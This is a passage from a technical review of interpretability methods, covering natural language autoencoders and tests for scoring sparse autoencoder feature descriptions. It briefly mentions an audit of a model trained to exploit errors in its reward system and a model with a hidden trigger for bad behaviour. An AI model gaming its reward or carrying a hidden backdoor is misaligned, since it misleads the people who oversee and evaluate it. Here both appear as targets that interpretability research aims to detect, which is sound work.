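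The decoder direction also lacks some information that a description needs, because it doesn't determine when the feature fires. In the earlier absorption example, the "starts with E" feature had the same decoder direction whether or not it fired on "elephant". An explainer given only this direction can't detect the exception. It also can't distinguish a "wait" feature that fires on the word alone from one that also needs a correction, if the two differ only in their bias. The explainer from He and colleagues has the same input, although its training rewards descriptions that fit the activations.

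### Putting whole activations into words

All these methods describe one feature at a time. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that describes an entire activation vector without using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a few paragraphs of text. The reconstructor sees only the text and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

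$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbalizer produced gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be thinking about at that point in a text. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

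Such a score shows that the text contains much of the information in the vector, at least for a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign that the two had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

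The verbalizer's text can contain false claims even when it allows good reconstruction. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

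Correlated properties are a particular problem, because the reconstructor can learn which ones occur together. Suppose again that the word "wait" and the opening of a correction each have their own direction of length 1, and that 90 of 100 "wait" tokens open a correction. If the text mentions only the word, the reconstructor's best estimate is the full "wait" direction plus 0.9 of the correction direction. The average squared error is then $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which is less than 5% of the original vectors' average squared length of 1.9, even though the text leaves out corrections. Conversely, given a strong "wait" component, the verbalizer might write that the author is correcting a mistake, because that is usually the case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues share this concern, since the verbalizer is a language model that could infer more than the vector contains.

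Reconstruction also can't show whether the model uses the information. To test this, the researchers edited the verbalizer's text and measured the effect on the model. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house". This is much better evidence that the plan was real than the reconstruction score is, though it concerns one claim in one text.

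A natural language autoencoder describes a vector on one token, so it doesn't replace a feature's description, which has to hold for every token on which the feature fires. Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute, generating about 500 tokens per vector. But they can suggest descriptions that a dictionary would miss. In an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward system, SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and natural language autoencoders also revealed the idea connecting these habits.

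### Properties without words

Every method here depends on texts that activate a feature, on descriptions based on such texts, or on summaries by another language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description weak evidence if only selected activating examples support it. Testing can eliminate bad candidates only if someone has proposed a better one. If no explainer suggests "a passage in which an earlier calculation will soon reappear with one number changed", the "wait" feature will be described as hesitation or correction.

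Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it possible for a feature to track a category with no human name, in which case an explainer can only choose the nearest familiar word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may also be in a form the model can't put into words. In their example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

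Training on activations doesn't fully solve this problem. It can favour the best of the candidates an explainer writes, but texts generated from an approximate description may still activate the feature because they also happen to have the property it doesn't name. And when every candidate fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the feature is about nothing, whether no explainer has tried the right words, or whether no such words exist.

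## How descriptions are scored against activations

A correct description of a feature should help someone who has never seen the feature predict when it fires. Researchers therefore give the description to another language model, called the scorer, together with texts that weren't used to write the description. They then compare the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activations. The tests differ in what the scorer predicts and on which texts, and two tests can rank the same pair of descriptions in opposite orders.

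### Simulation

The oldest test, simulation, comes from OpenAI's work on the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the description and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on every token in a set of texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the true activations $a_t$, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out for all tokens $t$ pooled together:

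$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so only the relative strengths of the predictions affect it.

OpenAI used this correlation in place of a test that intervenes on the neuron, which takes more compute. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the correlation was a reasonable substitute, and people also preferred the descriptions that scored well. But OpenAI warned that a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation. Simulation also leaves out a neuron's effects. If a neuron fires on periods, the description "periods" would get the same score whether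 the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps count sentences.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that it is more important for a description of an SAE feature to predict whether the feature fires than how strongly. Such a feature is inactive on almost every token, so a yes-or-no prediction can capture most of the variation in its activations. They introduced two tests that score descriptions on yes-or-no predictions.

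In detection, the scorer reads a short text and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the text has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the description. The marks fall on active tokens if the feature fires in the text and on other tokens if it doesn't. A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of other texts rejected}\right)$$

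A scorer that accepts every text gets 0.5. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. They took ten activating texts from each tenth of the activation distribution so that weak activations counted too.

Detection doesn't test which token activates the feature, while fuzzing is less sensitive to context. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal contracts, and the description is just "the word 'the'". Most short English texts contain "the", so in detection the scorer accepts nearly everything and gets about 0.5. In fuzzing, the marked token in a non-activating text is rarely "the", so the same description scores close to 1. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. Chen found that the way researchers place the marks in fuzzing can also give away the answer.

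Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched texts that activate the features. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

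Two further tests correlated less well with human judgments. One measures how much a description helps a language model predict the words of activating texts, and had a correlation of 0.34. The other uses a small model to turn the description and the texts into vectors, then checks whether activating texts lie closer to the description than other texts do. It cost only about $50 per 100,000 features but had a correlation of 0.32.

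### Specificity and purity

A scorer can also grade the texts on which a feature fires. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, using a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, as the scorer. Their rubric has four grades:

| Grade | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the marked tokens |
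| 2 | Loosely related to the marked tokens, or related to the words near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Templeton and colleagues graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features with straightforward descriptions. Strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weaker ones matched less often. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They couldn't tell whether these weak activations reflected the model's uncertainty, a flaw in the dictionary or a slightly wrong description.

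They call this measure specificity, because it concerns whether the property is present when the feature fires. When researchers treat the description as the predictor, they call the same quantity recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{activating texts that fit the description}}{\text{all activating texts}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{activating texts that fit the description}}{\text{all texts that fit the description}}$$

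The rubric does not measure precision, because it excludes texts that don't activate the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of most human studies, which test only whether a description matches the inputs that activate a neuron most.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature's sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the property. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language they tested. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids descriptions by generating texts similar to those that activate a feature and checking whether the feature fires on them too.

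Purity measures whether a feature activates strongly only on texts with the described property. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average precision of a ranking. A scorer labels ordinary texts by how well they fit the description, and the researcher ranks the texts by activation. For each text that fits, the researcher calculates the proportion of fitting texts among those ranked at or above it, then averages these proportions. If the texts ranked first, second and fourth out of five fit, the average precision is $(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4})/3 \approx 0.92$.

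These tests can disagree even with a flawless scorer. Suppose the invented "wait" feature again fires at 0.5 on 800 ordinary uses of "wait" and at 2.5 on 200 that open a correction, this time in a corpus of a million tokens with no other uses of the word. The scorer predicts 1 wherever the description fits and 0 elsewhere:

| Test | "The word 'wait'" | "'Wait' opening a correction" |
|---|---|---|
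| Simulation, over all tokens | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 1 | 0.6 |
| Purity | 1 | 1 |

The narrow description scores higher on simulation because the 200 strong activations account for 86% of the sum of squared activations. The description that names only the word scores higher on detection and fuzzing because the narrow one misses four-fifths of the activating texts. The two tie on purity, since each property holds for everything above some activation level. The word indicates when the feature fires at all, and the correction indicates when it fires strongly, so the choice of test partly determines what counts as a good description.

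### Why broad descriptions score well

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of a million tokens, and a broad description fits all of these and 50,000 others. The description's recall is 1, and it wrongly fits 50,000 of the 999,000 inactive tokens, or about 5%, so its balanced accuracy is about $(1 + 0.95)/2 \approx 0.97$. But only 1,000 of the 51,000 tokens that fit the description activate the feature, so its precision is about 2%.

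A sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens hides this problem. With 100 of each, the description would wrongly fit about five of the inactive tokens, which suggests a precision of 95%.

To check any score, we can damage a perfect description in a known way and see how far the score falls. Chen mentions sanity checks for scoring methods by Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), which follow this approach. In the same corpus, with every activation equally strong, the results are:

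| Tokens that fit the description | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 active tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the active tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All active tokens and 1,000 others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.71 |
| All active tokens and 50,000 others | 1 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Missing half the active tokens lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25, while doubling the description's coverage barely lowers it. An explainer that optimises balanced accuracy should therefore choose the broader description whenever the right one is uncertain. Correlation penalises the two mistakes almost equally, and *Beyond Top Activations* uses it in human studies for similar reasons.

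However, this advantage depends on computing the correlation over all the text. To save money, researchers usually run simulation on a small mix of top-activating and random texts, which rarely includes texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. For this reason, EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall.

### A test of GPT-4's neuron descriptions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters in practice. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and roughly 1,700 of the descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of these.

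For the precision test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. Precision was the share of these that made the neuron fire. For the recall test, phrases that activated the neuron were collected from a large corpus, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

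They combined the two measures into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions did contain information. But the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't indicate which descriptions were better. Because all 300 descriptions had high simulation scores, this doesn't show that simulation fails to separate good descriptions from terrible ones.

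Huang and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI computed each score from five top-activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

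They also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. The model reliably completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. They chose which neurons' activations to replace in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions, at random, or by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words.

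On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as random ones. The descriptions did better than chance only for numbers. Neurons chosen by measured activations had much larger effects, so the layers contained useful neurons that the descriptions failed to identify. But no single neuron could change the model's answer in any of the tasks tested. Part of the failure may therefore come from using individual neurons as the units, and the results don't carry over directly to SAE features.

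Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. A description has no definite precision until someone decides what it covers.

### Hard negatives

A direct way to counter the bias towards broad descriptions is to test them on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. In the base-rate example, the broad description wrongly fits 5% of random inactive tokens. If half of the inactive tokens in the test were instead chosen from those the description wrongly fits, balanced accuracy would fall to about 0.75, and if all of them were, it would fall to 0.5.

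In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tried to falsify descriptions using sentences similar to the activating ones. This exposed biases in existing methods, whose descriptions were often too broad and overlooked features with several unrelated triggers. They also divided descriptions into components and refined them through a branching series of revisions, and both changes improved the descriptions.

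*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds hard negatives another way, by taking texts on which the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. Researchers can also write hard negatives by hand. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the misspelling "rihgt" in computer code but not in ordinary English, which ruled out "typos" as a description. It also fired on code that divides by zero, so "typos in code" was too narrow, and they settled on errors in code.

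Hard negatives help to choose between correlated descriptions only if they separate the properties those descriptions name. Suppose the "wait" feature has an encoder bias of −4, so that it fires only when "wait" opens a correction. Derivations without corrections are similar to its activating texts and refute "reasoning in general", but they contain neither the word "wait" nor a correction, so they can't distinguish a description based on the word from one based on the correction. A search by topic might not find sentences that can, such as "Please wait in the lobby", which contains the word but no correction.

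Absorption can also lower a description's score. The "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short" because a feature with a partly similar decoder direction had absorbed that case, so a search for similar decoders could well select "short" as a hard negative. The test would then count "short" against the description "starts with S", even though the model still used the fact that the word starts with S. This is a real failure if the description is supposed to predict the feature's activations, but it provides little evidence about what the model represents.

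Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a description moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen texts of both kinds. For stronger support, they require hard negatives and counterexamples, and the description must also distinguish the feature from similar ones.

### Separating kinds of failure

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a description. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of 50 features from a Gemma 2 dictionary, in which 38% of the descriptions from EleutherAI's standard pipeline failed. Some of the failed descriptions were too broad, too narrow, or false. Others described the input when the feature was about the output, and a few were correct but unreadable.

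FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, separates such failures, as Chen notes. Each failure needs a different repair. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but when He and colleagues tested texts written from that description, the feature didn't fire at all. The description matched the topic of the examples but missed whatever triggered the feature. A description can pass that test and still have low purity if the feature fires just as strongly on unrelated texts. In that case, the description may need a second component.

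For other features, a better description of the input may not help much. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. A description of the feature's effect would be short and clear, but it would score poorly on tests based on activating texts.

### Scoring without a description

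When every description of a feature scores badly, the problem may be the explainer or the feature itself. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tries to separate these cases by testing the activating texts directly. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. Random tokens in the intruder are marked so that the judge can't identify it by a lack of marks.

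Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features and averaged 64%, or 78% on texts from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, although the features were generally easier for people than for the models.

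They also developed a version that needs less compute. It uses a small embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to check whether a new activating text lies closer to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. Fine-tuning the embedding model raised the correlation between its scores and human intruder scores from 0.42 to 0.78.

These tests measure coherence, meaning whether the texts have something recognisable in common, but don't identify what that is. If "wait" opens a correction in four texts and the fifth is a recipe, a judge can find the intruder by the word, the hesitation, the correction or the reasoning, so a perfect score would be expected under any of these four descriptions. Coherence doesn't guarantee that training found anything in the model either, since Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with partly random features scored 0.87 on interpretability,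 against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Paulo and Belrose also varied the test so that all five texts activated the same feature, but one came from a different part of the activation distribution. When four texts had the strongest activations and one had the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak examples and one strong one, it did so only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong example looked the most typical. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be simple on-off detectors of a single property. The "wait" feature with an encoder bias of −2.5 would behave this way, because its strong activations are all corrections and its weak ones aren't.

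The main advantage of these tests is that a judge can recognise a pattern without naming it. A high intruder score with poor description scores therefore suggests that researchers should look for a better description. If both kinds of score are low, the feature may still have a role that shows only in the model's output, or its texts may share something that takes more than 32 tokens to recognise.

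## What description scores do and do not show

A description that scores well on unseen texts helps predict when a feature fires. Researchers often draw stronger conclusions, for instance that the model learned to represent the property described, or that one dictionary has more meaningful features than another. Several groups have tested these conclusions by measuring the scores when the model is untrained, when parts of the dictionary are random, and when a rule that ignores the description replaces the scorer.

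### Models with random weights

If description scores measured what a language model had learned, they should be low before training, when its weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three random versions of each. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one of them they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

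The experiment also included a control in which descriptions should fail. It kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so two instances of "wait" had nothing in common.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 features per SAE and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

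One likely explanation is that random weights preserve much of the information in the input. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same properties are active at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still be used to look for them. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with ReLU units also kept this structure. SAEs reached a better balance of reconstruction and sparsity on word vectors that had passed through such a network, so the network may even have strengthened the structure. They leave open how much of the result comes from keeping the structure and how much from strengthening it.

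A defender of the scores can therefore reply that descriptions of features in a random model may be true. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model fires on "papers", whether the papers are abrasive sheets or a driver's documents. Its description is about the word "papers", and the feature does carry that information.

The reply doesn't cover another feature, from a model with random weights throughout, that fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as being about people or entities with authority over something, inventing a theme for a feature that only detects a token. Even a true description identifies only what activates the feature. An untrained model does not succeed at any task, so on accounts that tie content to use, none of its states is about anything yet.

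Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They point to research on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They also measured a difference in language models that the scores had missed. For each feature, they took the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its top texts, and calculated the entropy:

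$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Token entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on a single token and 2 bits for one that fires equally on four. Features in the random versions of the models usually had low entropy, and their description scores tended to fall as entropy rose. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a good description score.

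A good score is therefore stronger evidence of learning for some descriptions than for others. The description "the word 'wait'" could score almost perfectly in a random model. "Expressions of hesitation" would be harder to match, because it needs a feature that fires on words like "wait", "hmm" and "hold on", and a fully random model gives these words unrelated vectors. But entropy is only a rough guide to complexity. A feature that fires on "wait" only when it opens a correction has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. The control had consistently high entropy, even though its features followed no pattern that a description could capture.

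### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Besides ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they trained three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, while the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
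- **Frozen encoder:** encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature fires.

GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each dictionary and then judged which of 100 texts activated each one. The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90. The dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder, the mildest of the three restrictions, scored 0.87, which the paper also gives as 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

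The paper's other headline comparisons don't all come from the same baseline either. These are the averages over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, where a score of 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" changes the model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language people speak there. Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained dictionary with the frozen decoder on probing and with the soft-frozen decoder on editing. No single baseline matches the trained dictionary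 on every measure. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 78% of the variance in a middle layer of this model lies along one direction, so a dictionary may get much of its reconstruction score by reproducing that direction. This calls for caution in reading the variance figures but doesn't affect the description scores.

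An obvious objection is that a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn. A decoder direction $d$ at that distance from its random start $r$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is a direction perpendicular to $r$ that training can choose freely. If $u$ is a direction that the model uses, $d$ has a cosine of 0.6 with it. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so the learned part is about 30 times larger than chance would produce.

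Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any given true direction lies within the permitted range of any random start is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match, but not a cosine of 0.6. Their stricter limit gives better evidence. When each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random start, the learned part can be at most 0.31, yet probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. They also found that an ordinary SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most decoder directions were still close to their random starts, and 86% at the end. However, the comparison of limits didn't include description scores, and 0.31 is still about 15 times the typical cosine.

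The encoder matters more than the decoder for description scores because it determines when a feature fires. Training could change the encoder freely in both dictionaries with restricted decoders. A feature could therefore learn to detect corrections, and be accurately described as firing on "a writer correcting a step", while its decoder direction stayed mostly random. The score of 0.87 shows that a good description of when a feature fires is little evidence about its decoder direction, and so about what the feature adds to the reconstruction. It doesn't show that random detectors get good descriptions.

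The frozen encoder is the better test of random detectors, and its scores were much lower. Still, if the sample was typical, 30% of the dictionary is about 22,000 features. Someone who looked only at well-described features would therefore find thousands of them, even though the dictionary's encoder directions were never trained.

### Whether a feature keeps its score

A score is of little use if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues (July 2026) rescored features of SAEs for Pythia 160M and the open model Apertus 8B, changing one choice at a time. They used four corpora, five random draws of ten examples from each feature's top 100, two explainers and three paraphrases of each description. They then calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

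$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the coefficient is 0.75. By convention, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor.

The average score can stay the same even when the coefficient is poor. For example, three features might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one draw of examples and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on the next. The mean is 0.7 both times, but the ranking has reversed and the estimated coefficient is −1. Estimates can fall below zero when a feature's own scores differ more across draws than the features differ from each other.

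The coefficients for the two models, with Pythia first, were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

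Fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change tested, including changes in wording alone. Simulation and purity scores depended most on which examples were drawn. Detection was the most stable test overall, but its scores were also unreliable across corpora and draws of examples. Simulation and detection scores stayed stable when descriptions were paraphrased, which suggests that they depend on what a description means. However, Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the results look more stable.

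Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, for every test and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. These shares are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices.

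The small share attributed to SAE type doesn't prove that the tests miss real differences, since the three types compared might produce equally interpretable features. But the tests also gave different answers about which type was better. On Pythia, the largest gap was 0.44 standard deviations, between a Matryoshka and a standard SAE on simulation, while the same two scored equally on fuzzing.

The best defence of the scores is that random errors shrink when researchers average over many features. If each feature's score varies independently by about 0.15 between draws, the mean over 250 features varies by $0.15/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.01$. Testing each feature on more texts would also reduce the error. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten activating and ten other texts, so one changed verdict would move balanced accuracy by 0.05. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each.

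A change of corpus or explainer can cause an error that affects most features in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove it. The mean simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across corpora. Comparing two dictionaries under identical settings is therefore much safer than comparing scores from two papers.

Averaging also doesn't help with picking out individual features. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. Comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws and treating the scores with caution if the coefficient is below 0.5.

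Not every difference in scores between corpora is an error. A feature for Python code, for example, has little to detect in novels. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but note that scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which they consider similar collections of general web text. The two are not fully comparable, however, because the Pile also contains code, books and scientific papers.

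The explainer also wrote a new description for each corpus, so the corpus and the description changed together. A low score on fiction could mean that the feature has no clear pattern there or that the explainer described it badly. Scoring every description on every corpus would separate these possibilities. If a description written from worked solutions consistently scored lower on fiction, by more than scores vary between samples of the same corpus, the difference would probably be real.

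### Rules that never read the description

Even a perfectly repeatable score might not depend on the description. Chen checked for this by writing simple rules that use only how a test was built and comparing them with language-model scorers on the same items.

The clearest case is how Neuronpedia marks tokens for fuzzing. In a text that activates the feature, the software marks every token with at least 30% of that text's highest activation. In each text that doesn't activate the feature, it marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens per activating text, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which usually get no mark in the activating texts, so the texts that don't activate the feature tend to have more marks.

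Suppose that in every activating text, the "wait" feature fires at 2.5 on "wait" and at 0.4 on the comma after it. The threshold for a mark is $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$, so only "wait" is marked. But two tokens are active, so $n = 2$, and every non-activating text has two marks. A rule that accepts a text unless it has exactly two marks is therefore always right, regardless of the description. Chen found a real feature with this pattern, and the rule classified all 25 of its texts correctly.

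Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model scorers averaged 0.838. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Chen gave the rule the value of $n$, which the software calculates from the activations. A second rule doesn't need $n$ and accepts any text with fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the same test. Chen fixed this rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against the scorers' 0.844. Results on a small set of Gemma 2 features were too uncertain to show whether it beat the scorers.

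Simulation has similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732 with the actual activity.

Chen therefore proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about a description. Let $e$ be the real description, $\tilde{e}$ a description shuffled in from another feature, and $S_G$ the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves on the same items. Then a scorer $f$ should satisfy

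$$\text{score}(f; e) > S_G \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_G$$

The first condition means that the scorer does better than anyone could by exploiting how the test was built. The second means that it loses this advantage when given the wrong description.

Chen built a cleaner simulation test from ordinary web text to show that a scorer can meet this standard. It had 49 GPT-2 features, each with about five activating and five random passages of 64 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation could fall at any position. Always predicting the same position now gave a correlation of at most 0.015, even when Chen chose the position afterwards. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from identifying the right tokens within a passage rather than the right passages.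 Llama 3.1 8B also did better with the real descriptions, scoring 0.194 compared with 0.019 for shuffled ones.

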